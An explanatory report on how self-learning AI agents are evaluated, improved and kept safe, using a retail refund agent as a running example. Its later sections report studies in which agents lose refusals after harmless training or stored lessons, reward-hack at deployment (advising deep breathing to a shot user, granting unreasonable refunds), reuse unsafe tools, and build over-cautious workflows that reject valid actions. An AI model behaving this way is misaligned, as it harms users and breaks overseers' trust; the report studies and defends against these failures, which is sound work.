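A language model makes a choice at every token, so even a short ticket involves hundreds of steps. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses the same problem in training by controlling the product of the weights instead of using it directly, which reduces noise but makes the correction inexact. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids weights. It uses the logs to build a simulation of how the environment responds, then runs the new agent in it, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

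Safe policy improvement uses logs more cautiously. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) counts how often each combination of situation and action occurs in the logs. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. Elsewhere, it moves towards whatever worked best. The paper proves that, with high probability, the new policy is no worse than the baseline beyond a small margin. If the refund agent has 4,000 tickets about damaged kitchenware and six about damaged hearing aids, it may change how it handles kitchenware but must handle hearing aids as before. If the threshold is set very high, the new policy is the same as the baseline and the agent doesn't improve.

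*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) relaxes this rule by allowing small changes where data are thin. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) covers unwritten baselines, such as the habits of human staff. In its experiments, estimating the baseline from the logs reduced performance only slightly. For a language agent, the harder problem is probably counting how often each situation appears in the logs, because no two customers write the same message. Someone has to decide which tickets count as the same situation, and a careless grouping could treat tickets about hearing aids and kettles alike.

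### Trials that reach no customer

In a shadow run, the candidate agent receives live tickets and logs what it would do, while the current agent does the work. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests shadow runs for high-risk uses such as clinical software. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places them after offline tests and simulation and before a canary release, in which the candidate does a small share of the real work.

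Shadow runs can find faults that isolated tests miss. In an experiment on embodied agents, which act through a physical or simulated body, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found 60% of the detected faults in a sandbox (a closed test environment) and the other 40% only in shadow runs. Problems with repeated attempts appeared only under live timing. However, shadow runs don't show the consequences of the shadow agent's choices. If it chooses to offer a replacement when the incumbent gives a refund, the log records that choice but not how the customer would have responded, and the rest of the conversation follows from the refund.

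An agent can try new behaviour on simulated users, but they are easier to serve than people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench's 165 retail and airline tasks, then repeated the tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. People wrote short messages in 29% of turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o as a simulated customer. Simulators gave all their details at once and rarely got angry. Changing one simulator's instructions to make it more realistic improved some of its habits but made it less realistic overall.

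τ-bench's automatic database check was also unreliable. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failures. They judged the agent unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of the conversations marked as passes.

Simulations also represent some customers worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent using GPT-4o completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The simulated results were also further from the real ones for AAVE speakers. Overall, simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones. Some of that pattern may be due to chance, because the researchers sorted tasks by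 only five simulated runs each, and an agent that fails a task in all five runs would often complete it occasionally if given more.

A third approach is to save a snapshot of the environment before a task and let the agent try again in a copy. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can save an agent's files and running programs, restore them, or branch them into several copies. The system added only 1% to 3% to completion time in system and database administration tasks.

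### Seven extra attempts for one piece of feedback

Tan and colleagues used snapshots to get around the limits that a single attempt places on exploration. Their testbed, DEAL, has 2,000 research tasks built from 252 AI papers and their code, and 2,200 office tasks built from company files, such as turning retention data into a spreadsheet. Of these, 400 are held out for testing. In the rest, the agent delivers one result per task and receives a score between 0 and 1 with a written comment. Both come from a simulated user, a larger model (Gemma4-31B-IT) with a rubric that the agent can't see.

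Their method, self-rewarded exploration, has five steps:

1. The system saves the workspace before the agent starts.
2. The agent does the task, delivers the result and gets its only feedback.
3. In separate copies of the saved workspace, the agent does the task seven more times without seeing the feedback.
4. A frozen copy of the original model reads the delivered attempt and its feedback and writes a rubric. The same frozen model then scores each extra attempt three times, and the system takes the median.
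5. GRPO compares the seven scores and updates the weights.

The comparison excludes the user's score because the model tends to give higher scores than the user does. In a sample of 100 tasks, the delivered attempt was clearly better than average in 54. Mixing the two kinds of score would have taught the model to avoid 29 of those 54 attempts.

A constant bias in the model's scores does no harm, since GRPO subtracts the group's average. If the remaining error in each score is at most ε, the attempt with the highest self-score is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Extra attempts therefore help when the best of seven beats a single attempt by more than 2ε on average. In the same sample, a random attempt earned 29.9 points out of 100, the best of the seven earned 60.1, and the one with the highest self-score earned 50.2. When the rubric ignored the user's feedback, the selected attempt earned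 44.1.

The main experiment used Gemma4-E4B-IT, a model small enough for companies to run themselves. Tan and colleagues compared their method with a frozen agent and three other methods. CASCADE retrieves successful past cases, EvoSkill turns feedback into written skills, and REINFORCE++ trains the model's weights only on the delivered attempts.

| Method | Research: gain during use | Research: held-out score | Office: gain during use | Office: held-out score |
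|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill | −1.1 | 26.9 | −6.5 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| Self-rewarded exploration | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

The method also scored highest on every test with a second model, Qwen3.5-9B. Repeating the research experiment with the tasks in a different order gave 40.7, close to the original 41.2.

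Self-rewarded exploration's advantage over simpler training is smaller than it appears in the table. The extra attempts raised training time from 18 hours to 24 on eight high-end processors, and REINFORCE++ reached 38.4 on the research tasks when given the same computing time. With only three or five extra attempts, self-rewarded exploration scored 33.9 and 36.5, below plain REINFORCE++. With seven attempts but no user feedback in the rubric, it scored 37.4. So the method seems to need both a fairly large group of attempts and the user's one verdict.

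The main reason for caution is that the feedback is simulated. The model that plays the user inspects the files and applies a detailed rubric, while real users are often vague or silent. When Tan and colleagues made 80% of the comments deliberately misleading, a short training run reached 29.0, compared with 28.2 without feedback and 21.3 without training. But the numerical scores in that test remained correct, and an annoyed customer's scores might not be.

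The held-out scores also came from rubrics, so the agent may partly have learned what such rubrics reward. On 80 separate research tasks that code checks, the score rose only from 35.4 to 38.6. These tasks were less similar to the training tasks, which could also explain the smaller gain.

### What may the agent explore?

Permission to use a tool doesn't by itself mean the agent may experiment with it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes by how far they can be undone. The refund examples and likely victims below are this report's additions.

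| Class | What recovery takes | Refund-agent example | Who bears an error | Suggested autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading the delivery record before the order | Nobody, apart from a short delay | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved state | Changing a private label on a ticket | Staff | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | Another action at a known, limited cost | Sending a replacement kettle | The retailer | Ask, or use an approved budget |
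| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Locking an account | The customer | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Sending an address to the wrong person | The customer | Never act alone |

The agent could explore freely in classes R0 and R1, and within a budget in R2. In R3 and R4, it should explore only in shadow runs or copies, where no real action follows. A company that is unsure of a tool's rating should choose the higher class, because when Sufi reviewed 148 tools with an AI's help, 67 ratings were higher than in the draft list and 75 matched it.

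Waghmare and Sufi stress that reversibility does not measure severity. Read strictly, their scheme would put even an ordinary reply in R4, because nobody can take back a message that a customer has read. The retailer therefore also needs a limit on cost. Twenty failed trials put $1,200 at risk on $60 kettles and $40,000 on $2,000 sofas. The conservative constraint treats both as 16 lost successes unless the reward includes money.

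A retailer can accept a loss of its own, such as an unnecessary replacement, but a customer wrongly denied a refund never agreed to take part in a trial. The least harmful trial lets the customer choose between the usual refund and something new. Where it can, the retailer should apply the constraint separately to different groups of customers. Otherwise most failures could affect people the agent already serves badly, like the older speakers in Seshadri and colleagues' study.

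Snapshots let an agent explore more, but only where they can capture what it changes. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an engineer can always roll back what an agent has read and concluded, but can only partly roll back its effects on the world. For example, a copy of the agent's workspace doesn't include a payment company's records. Guo and colleagues handle outside services by recording an action that undoes each change and rejecting requests they can't reverse. Their prototype does this for databases and assumes nobody else is changing the same data.

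Undoing an agent's changes by restoring a saved version of a file can erase other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and then let a colleague edit it. Restoring the earlier saved version erased the colleague's work every time. A more careful method kept the colleague's edit when it was in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line.

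The snapshot also doesn't include the customer. The agent can retry the kettle ticket in a copy of the shop, and code can check whether each attempt followed the refund policy. But only a real customer can show whether they would have welcomed a replacement, and this customer has already received the refund, so their situation has changed since the snapshot.

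## What can an agent lose as it learns?

Suppose the refund agent learns in March to ask for the order number whenever a customer leaves it out. In April a new web form fills in the number automatically, so asking only annoys people, and the agent learns to act at once. In May a customer emails without an order number, and the agent, having lost the skill of asking, guesses which order they mean. An agent can also lose a safeguard. After thousands of tickets in which quick action went well, it might give a customer's address to a stranger who asks for it, although it would have refused in March.

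An agent can lose skills or become less safe as it learns, and a test for one loss can miss the other. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can forget a skill without becoming less safe, and that a model can gain ability from training while its refusals become less reliable.

### Four changing streams of tasks

Researchers usually test self-learning agents on one kind of task, which can't show what happens to old skills when the work changes. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues, at the Canadian institute Mila and Google DeepMind, tested this with agents that used Gemini 3.6 Flash. The model's weights stayed frozen, so only the harness could change. The agents did 50 training tasks of one kind, then 50 of the next, and nobody told them when the kind of task changed. After each attempt they learned only whether they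 had succeeded. There were four streams:

- **Topic:** questions about three databases, one database after another.
- **Workflow:** requests that the agent carries out by calling software functions. In the first 50 the user leaves out a necessary detail, so the agent should ask for it. In the next 50 nothing is missing, and the benchmark penalises needless questions.
- **Domain:** simulated science experiments, then function calls, then a database.
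- **Compound:** two databases, then both kinds of function-calling task.

After every 50 tasks, the researchers tested the agent on separate tasks of every kind in the stream, including kinds it hadn't met yet. Let Bₖ be the original agent's accuracy on tasks of kind k, and A(t, k) the accuracy after t training tasks. If training on kind k ends at task eₖ and the whole stream ends at task T, then

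plasticity: Pₖ = A(eₖ, k) − Bₖ

forgetting: Fₖ = max(0, A(eₖ, k) − A(T, k))

interference: Iₖ = the average of max(0, Bₖ − A(t, k)) over all tests before training on k begins

Plasticity is how much an agent improves at a kind of task while training on it. Forgetting is how much worse it gets at those tasks after that training, and interference is how much other training worsens its performance on them before that training. Stability is the sum of average forgetting and average interference with the sign reversed, so the best possible score is zero.

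GEPA, which rewrites the agent's prompt, illustrates the measures. Accuracy on the first database in the topic stream rose from 52.5% to 60.0% while the agent trained on it, a plasticity of 7.5 points. Accuracy on that database then fell to 56.0% while the agent learned the second database and to 50.5% by the end of the third. Forgetting was therefore 9.5 points, and final accuracy on the first database was two points lower than before training.

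Across the four streams, the averages in percentage points were:

| Method | Plasticity | Stability | Gain at the end of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | +6.2 | −4.3 | +3.7 |
| ReasoningBank | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.5 |
| Meta-Harness | +2.2 | −2.1 | +1.4 |

All three methods improved the agent on average, though each gained less than a point on the topic stream. GEPA learned the most and also lost the most. Meta-Harness scored nearly as well as ReasoningBank on stability, but on two streams this was only because its acceptance check rejected at least half of the proposed changes. The check tested each change only on the current kind of task, so it protected older skills only by letting fewer changes through. Without the check, stability on the workflow stream fell from −0.5 to −5.5.

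Small differences in these averages may be noise. Most of the accuracies come from 50 tasks with eight attempts each, which leaves a standard error of up to 2.5 points. The formulas also count every chance drop as a loss but never count a chance rise as a gain, so an agent that hadn't changed could show up to 1.4 points of forgetting on average. Drops of 9.5 points are much too large to be explained this way.

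### One prompt for every task

GEPA keeps everything it has learned in a single shared prompt, so new rules leave less room for old ones. In the topic stream, rules about the first database made up all of the learned text after 50 tasks, 75% after 100 and 40% after 150, and accuracy on that database fell as their share shrank. In the compound stream, when the function-calling tasks arrived, GEPA condensed seven sections about databases from a total of 3,386 characters into one section of 1,034, and a four-point gain on the second database disappeared.

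This doesn't always happen. In the domain stream, GEPA kept six sections about science experiments word for word, added new sections, and forgot nothing about the experiments. But GEPA has no rule for when to add and when to condense, so a company can't rely on it to preserve old lessons.

A shared prompt can also harm tasks the agent hasn't trained on yet. After the agent trained on the two databases in the compound stream, the prompt included instructions to inspect files and run test queries before submitting anything. This is good advice for databases, but when a user left out a detail, the agent used its tools to look around instead of asking. Accuracy on such requests fell to 6.8 points below the original agent's before the agent had trained on any of them.

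The worst forgetting came from tasks that looked alike but needed opposite procedures. In the workflow stream, the original agent asked for a missing detail in at most 6% of cases. Training with GEPA raised this rate to 30% and accuracy by 15.5 points. After the agent then did 50 tasks in which asking was pointless, the rate fell to 11% and only 2.5 points of the accuracy gain remained.

A conditional rule, such as "Ask if a required detail is missing, and otherwise act," would have worked for both kinds of task. But no task in the second half had a missing detail, so dropping the condition caused no errors at the time. The refund agent that stops asking for order numbers in April makes the same mistake.

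### Similar requests, different procedures

ReasoningBank keeps the prompt fixed and loads the stored lesson whose original task is most similar to the new one. This works well when tasks are very different from each other. Once the agent in the domain stream had lessons about experiments, function calls and databases, it never loaded one from the wrong domain.

An agent that retrieves lessons by similarity loads the nearest one even when nothing in the store is relevant. An agent that had learned only about databases read a database lesson before every function-calling task, and accuracy on requests with a missing detail fell by up to 3.2 points. A minimum similarity score would block some of these lessons, but it can't separate different kinds of tasks with similarly worded requests. For a request with a missing detail, the closest stored request scored 0.84 on average, whether the stored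 requests were also missing details or were complete.

By the end of the workflow stream, the agent retrieved a lesson from tasks in which it should act at once for 52% of requests with a missing detail, and a 12.5-point gain had shrunk to 4.5 points. The similarity score measures what a request is about, which isn't enough to determine what the agent should do. A retailer would do better to have code decide when the lesson about order numbers applies, by checking whether the ticket contains an order number.

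### Forgetting in the weights

Training the weights can damage old skills too. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, explain the damage with a short calculation. Suppose the weights are as good as any nearby ones for the old tasks, and training takes one small step to improve the new task. The error on the old tasks then rises by about

½ η² gᵀHg

Here η is the size of the step and g is the gradient, which points in the direction in which the new task's error rises fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. H measures how sharply the old tasks' error rises in each direction. The harm therefore depends on the step's direction as well as its size. A large step can be harmless if the old tasks don't depend on the weights it changes.

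This suggests protecting the weights that matter most to old tasks. Training can add a penalty to the new task's error:

(λ/2) Σ wᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

where wᵢ is the estimated importance of weight i to the old tasks and λ sets the strength of the protection. In a simple case, the new task alone would move a weight by 1 unit, and the penalty reduces this to 1/(1 + λwᵢ). With λ = 1, a weight of no importance still moves by 1, while one with an importance of 9 moves by only 0.1. A stronger penalty preserves more and also slows learning on the new task.

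Yu and colleagues applied the same idea to an agent's workflow, using customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. A model revised the workflow to handle difficult tasks, and in one version it also received a list of behaviours to keep from the original workflow. When GPT-5.1 made the revisions, success on simple tasks was 52.8% with the list and 41.8% without it. Success on difficult tasks was 33.4% with the list and 23.9% without it.

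Protection did not reduce performance here because the unprotected workflow had become too cautious. It had so many validation steps that the agent rejected valid actions and abandoned tasks it could have finished. The size of the benefit is uncertain because some of the test sets seem to be small. On simple airline tasks, the difference between 57.1% and 64.3% could be one extra success out of 14.

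Replay, also called rehearsal, mixes data from old tasks into the training data for new ones. If an update makes the model worse at an old task, the errors on that task's examples move the weights back toward values that work for it. Shopify does something similar when it trains each new model on all the examples it has accumulated.

Replay may not help a shared prompt. Chen and colleagues reran the compound stream with all four kinds of task in random order, so every kind stayed in use. GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, ReasoningBank's fell from 2.8 to 2.3, and Meta-Harness's rose from 0.8 to 1.9. Under GEPA, rules for different tasks still competed for space in the prompt. Replay should work better for weights, because they can store far more and one training step can combine corrections from many tasks. The experiment trained no weights, so it doesn't show how much better.

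Replay also protects only the skills its sample covers. A random sample of old tickets can easily miss product recalls, so the retailer should choose replay tickets by type and set a minimum number for rare but important types.

On-policy training should also limit forgetting, because it reinforces only things the model already does. This tends to keep its behaviour closer to where it started than imitating another model's answers would. But on-policy data come from current tasks, so if nobody asks about recalls this month, no reward helps maintain the agent's skill at handling them.

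### Harmless training can weaken refusals

A model can also lose its learned tendency to refuse harmful requests. According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), research in 2023 found that fine-tuning can shift a model's refusals. Gong and colleagues describe later studies that covered both harmful and harmless training data and produced defences such as Safe LoRA, which constrains the update to protect safety. They consider it an open question whether such defences last through a long series of different updates.

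Ordinary refund tickets contain few requests that the agent should refuse, so if training on them weakens refusals, little in the data corrects this. Shao and colleagues, in their study of misevolution, suggest that refusals may also weaken because developers usually add safety training late in a model's development, and its effects may be shallow enough for further training to erode.

Shao and colleagues tested models with 7 and 14 billion parameters trained by Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding puzzles, solves them, and learns from whether a program confirms its answers. They also tested a 70-billion-parameter model that another team had trained on planning tasks in generated environments. Every model became less safe, even when its training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When they ran Absolute-Zero themselves for 200 steps and tested the model every ten,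 safety declined gradually. Absolute-Zero trains a model on its own fresh attempts, so using on-policy data didn't preserve refusals here.

A small model trained to operate a computer lost more specific habits. Before it trained on tasks built around its own failures, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards it followed such instructions and clicked on such sites.

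### How memories of harmless work weaken refusals

An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B fix ordinary software bugs for three rounds and write down strategies that worked. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious programs. It refused 159 (99.4%) without the strategies and 87 (54.4%) with them. With the strategies, it fully complied with 33 requests (20.6%), up from one, and its other 40 answers fell between refusal and full compliance.

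*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) independently found the same pattern in seven models that had stored lessons only from harmless tasks. With ReasoningBank, GPT-4o's compliance with harmful requests in a web browser rose from 37% to 51%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17% to 22%. Replacing the lessons with extra instructions of the same length returned compliance to 38% and 17%, so the increase came from the content of the lessons, not the longer prompt.

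The stored lessons described how to get things done and almost never when to stop. A lesson about lighting something helps with ordinary household tasks, but also with a request to start a dangerous fire. Loading more lessons at once made the agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless.

Some of this lost safety had come from incompetence rather than good judgement. In tests with simulated household robots, 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, arose because a lesson had taught the agent to format its output correctly. Formatting errors had previously kept it from completing the harmful task. An agent that becomes more competent at everything also becomes more competent at harmful tasks, so a rise in harmful successes doesn't always mean that it has become more willing to do harm.

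Agents seem much less likely to do harm that nobody asked for if they have learned only from harmless work than if that work included unsafe requests. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents turn past work into written skills and then gave them new, harmless tasks. The agents caused harm in 13.1% of the new tasks on average when the past work included unsafe requests, compared with 1.5% when it was all harmless.

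An agent that learns from unsafe requests may save a harmful step inside an otherwise useful procedure and repeat it for an innocent user. Attackers can exploit this. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) warns that an attack that would once have ended with the conversation can persist in an agent's memory or skills through later updates.

### Copying a past success

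Memory can also lead an agent to repeat actions that earned good feedback before, in situations where they do harm. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a memory of medical conversations in which reassurance and deep breathing had earned good feedback. When a new user said they had been shot, it reassured them and suggested deep breathing.

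The refund case shows that this loss can start suddenly. An agent using Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds and took a ten-question safety test after every ten. Its behaviour was stable until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By the test at round 60, its safety had collapsed. A single ticket seems to have been enough to cause this, whereas training on coding puzzles had worn refusals down gradually.

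For the main test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases by hand in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request. On average, seven leading models behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases when given the history and in none without it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the design on 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They also tried an explicit safety warning in the prompt. Averaging their results over the models gives these rates of unsafe behaviour:

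| Area | No history | With history | With history and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Some newer models were still vulnerable. GPT-5.2 made no unsafe choices in finance but made them in every customer-service case, even with the warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved safely in all 40 cases with the history.

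This isn't an independent replication, because the two studies come from the same laboratory and share authors. With 40 cases split across four areas, one case can move a model's score in an area by ten points. Both studies used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, though Shao and colleagues also had a person assess the answers. The newer models behaved unsafely in nearly half of the sales cases without any history, while Shao and colleagues found no unsafe behaviour in sales without a history. Either the newer models are less safe in sales or the two tests weren't equally strict.

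The biggest limitation of this evidence is that the histories were written by hand. The tests show that a misleading record can make a capable model act badly, but not how often ordinary work produces such a record. The 100-round experiment comes closer to measuring that frequency, though it used one older model and simulated customers.

### Risks from tools and workflows

An agent that writes its own tools may reuse one on a task where the tool is unsafe. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and prompted the agent to write a tool, and the second was similar but had a security risk. The agents handled the second task unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records and left in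 ages and postcodes, which can identify patients.

The rate was lower in the newer models Liu and colleagues tested, at 24% to 56%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made no unsafe choices in the memory test, had a rate of 40% here.

It isn't clear how much of this harm comes from learning. A model that writes insecure code would probably have made some of the same mistakes if it had written a new program for the second task. Liu and colleagues report a failure rate of zero before the agents could learn, but they counted only failures that involved a stored tool, so the rate was almost certain to be zero.

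Agents were even worse at judging other people's code. Shao and colleagues offered them 371 software packages with hidden malicious code, and the most careful model declined only 7.3%. Newer models still accepted 82% to 95% in Liu and colleagues' tests.

Changes to the workflow can weaken refusals too. Shao and colleagues used a program to search for the best way to organise an agent's work on short programming problems. In the winning workflow, the agent made three separate attempts, and a model then picked the best answer or combined them. The refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the model tended to pick detailed answers, and a harmful program has more detail than a refusal.

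This effect can be strong. If the selecting step avoids refusals whenever it can, the agent refuses only when all three attempts are refusals. With a 36.3% chance of refusal on each attempt, and independent attempts, that happens 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. In practice, attempts at the same request tend to have the same outcome, so something else in the new workflow probably contributed. A retailer could weaken its agent's safeguards in the same way by having it draft three replies and sending the one that looks most helpful.

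### Protections and their cost

The easiest protection to add is an instruction. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and to decide for itself in each case. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. A similar instruction cut unsafe behaviour in the 40 hand-written cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. A safety instruction in the selecting step of the workflow raised the refusal rate only from 5.6% to 13.1%.

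Instructions worked best when they told the agent exactly what to check. Qwen3-235B declined 69.0% of malicious software packages when told to assess whether a package was safe before using it, up from 7.3%. The test included only malicious packages, so it doesn't show how many safe ones the agent would also have declined.

Additional safety training after self-training did little for one Absolute-Zero model. It raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training, and used more computing power.

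Letting an agent correct its memory may reduce unsafe answers more than safety instructions alone. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, gave agents a mixture of sound and misleading memories and let new ones accumulate over three rounds. By the third round, Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers to 77% of questions. Safety instructions cut this to 45%, and adding a tool for correcting memories cut it to 17%. The gains were much smaller on tasks that involved other tools, where the rate was 83% with neither measure, 84% with safety instructions and 70% with the correction tool added. The benchmark's main score counts unsafe answers, so it wouldn't show whether agents also wrongly changed useful memories.

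Storing examples of refusals can make agents refuse too much. When Zhao and colleagues added such examples to memory, the agents complied with fewer harmful requests but also completed fewer harmless tasks. When the refund agent stores a refusal, it should therefore include the reason. "Refused to give out the address because the caller failed the identity check" is much less likely to block honest customers than "Refused to give out the address."

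Mao and colleagues tested how several protections affect the safety and usefulness of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Their method, SafeEvolve, uses a model to look for unsafe passages in each new skill, deletes them, and retires skills that later contribute to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a deletion only if the skill still works on a few harmless tasks. SecureClaw applies fixed security rules, and ClawKeeper adds safety skills and a separate monitoring program. The "usefulness only" version uses SafeEvolve's controls but ignores safety when deciding which skills to keep.

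| Protection | New tasks with harm | New tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| Usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |

SafeEvolve prevented most of the harm but lowered usefulness by 12.7 points, while SafeEvolve-UP kept nearly all of that benefit and lowered usefulness by only 1.3 points. SecureClaw did better than SafeEvolve-UP on both measures, and even the version that ignored safety cut harm by more than half. Removing poor skills may also remove many unsafe ones. Each row covers 150 tasks. SafeEvolve and SecureClaw differed by only one task in harm but by 29 in tasks completed, and the larger difference is harder to attribute to chance.

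None of these protections made the agent much more likely to refuse. It still carried out 66% to 69% of the harmful requests in its earlier work, compared with 70% without protection. Checking skills keeps one customer's harmful request from affecting the next customer, but a separate safeguard is still needed against the first request. For the refund agent, that could be a limit in the payment system, which the agent can't unlearn because the limit isn't part of the agent.

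## Why does an agent's behaviour change when nobody meant it to?

The refund agent can get worse in a month when it learns nothing, because it depends on customers, policies, software and a supplier that all keep changing. The causes are easiest to sort by what moved:

| What moved | Example with the refund agent | Possible with the weights frozen? |
|---|---|---|
| Users and their requests | After Christmas, many people return gifts that someone else ordered, so they have no order number | Yes |
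| Company rules and facts | The retailer cuts the return period from 60 days to 30, but the agent's instructions still say 60 | Yes |
| Tools and their interfaces | The order lookup starts giving prices in cents, and the agent tries to refund $6,000 for a $60 kettle | Yes |
| The supplier's model | The model starts adding a friendly sentence to the refund amount, and the payment tool can't read it | Yes, if only the supplier's servers or settings changed |
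| The harness | An engineer limits replies to 50 words, and the agent stops explaining its refusals | Yes |
| Accumulated memory | Dozens of notes about damaged goods start turning up in tickets about late parcels | Yes |

Pinning the agent to a fixed model version therefore protects the retailer from only some of the changes in one row of the table. Replaying old tickets can reveal a changed tool or prompt, but not a change in what customers ask for. The judge can also change, which shifts the scores even when the agent stays the same.

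The way people use an agent can change quickly. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents. In February 2026 the agent wrote practically all the committed code in under 20% of sessions, and within months that share had passed 50%. Users kept 65% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. The agent may have done better work, or users may have checked it less, so even a rising score can be hard to interpret when the way people use the agent has changed.

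### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the product around the model:

| In effect | What Anthropic changed | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
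| 26 March to 10 April | Deleted old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | Faster, cheaper restarts | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices |
| 16 to 20 April | Told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 in its final reply | Less wordy output | Worse code |

Deleting old reasoning did the most damage to the agent's working record, because of a bug. The software should have cleared the reasoning once, when the user came back, but it did so again on every later turn. As a result, Claude kept editing files while losing the record of why it had made its earlier edits. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits sooner, because the servers had to reprocess text they would normally have cached.

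These faults looked like one general decline because they affected different people at different times. The lower default effort affected anyone who hadn't changed the setting, while the bug affected only sessions that had been idle. A user could notice a decline in March, an improvement on 10 April and another decline six days later. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

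Each fault got past Anthropic's tests for a different reason. Internal tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster. Anthropic accepted that trade-off, which it now calls a mistake. The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and internal use. It occurred only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One, a change to how the product displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

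The word limits had gone through several weeks of testing with no measured loss. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits. A single bad result among many tests could be chance, but the same drop in two models makes that less likely.

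Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. It promised to have more staff use the exact public version, and to send instructions meant for one model only to that model. It will also give any change that might make the agent less intelligent a longer trial period and a gradual release. Anthropic is also improving its automated code reviewer. When given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug in the original change, but Opus 4.6 did not.

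Companies that had built their own agents on the same models through Anthropic's API (the interface software uses to call a model) were unaffected, so monitoring the model alone would not have revealed the change.

### When the supplier changes the model

In 2023, many users came to believe that OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. When asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4 was right 84.0% of the time in March and 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's March version did, and its answers averaged 638 characters, but the June version's answers averaged four characters.

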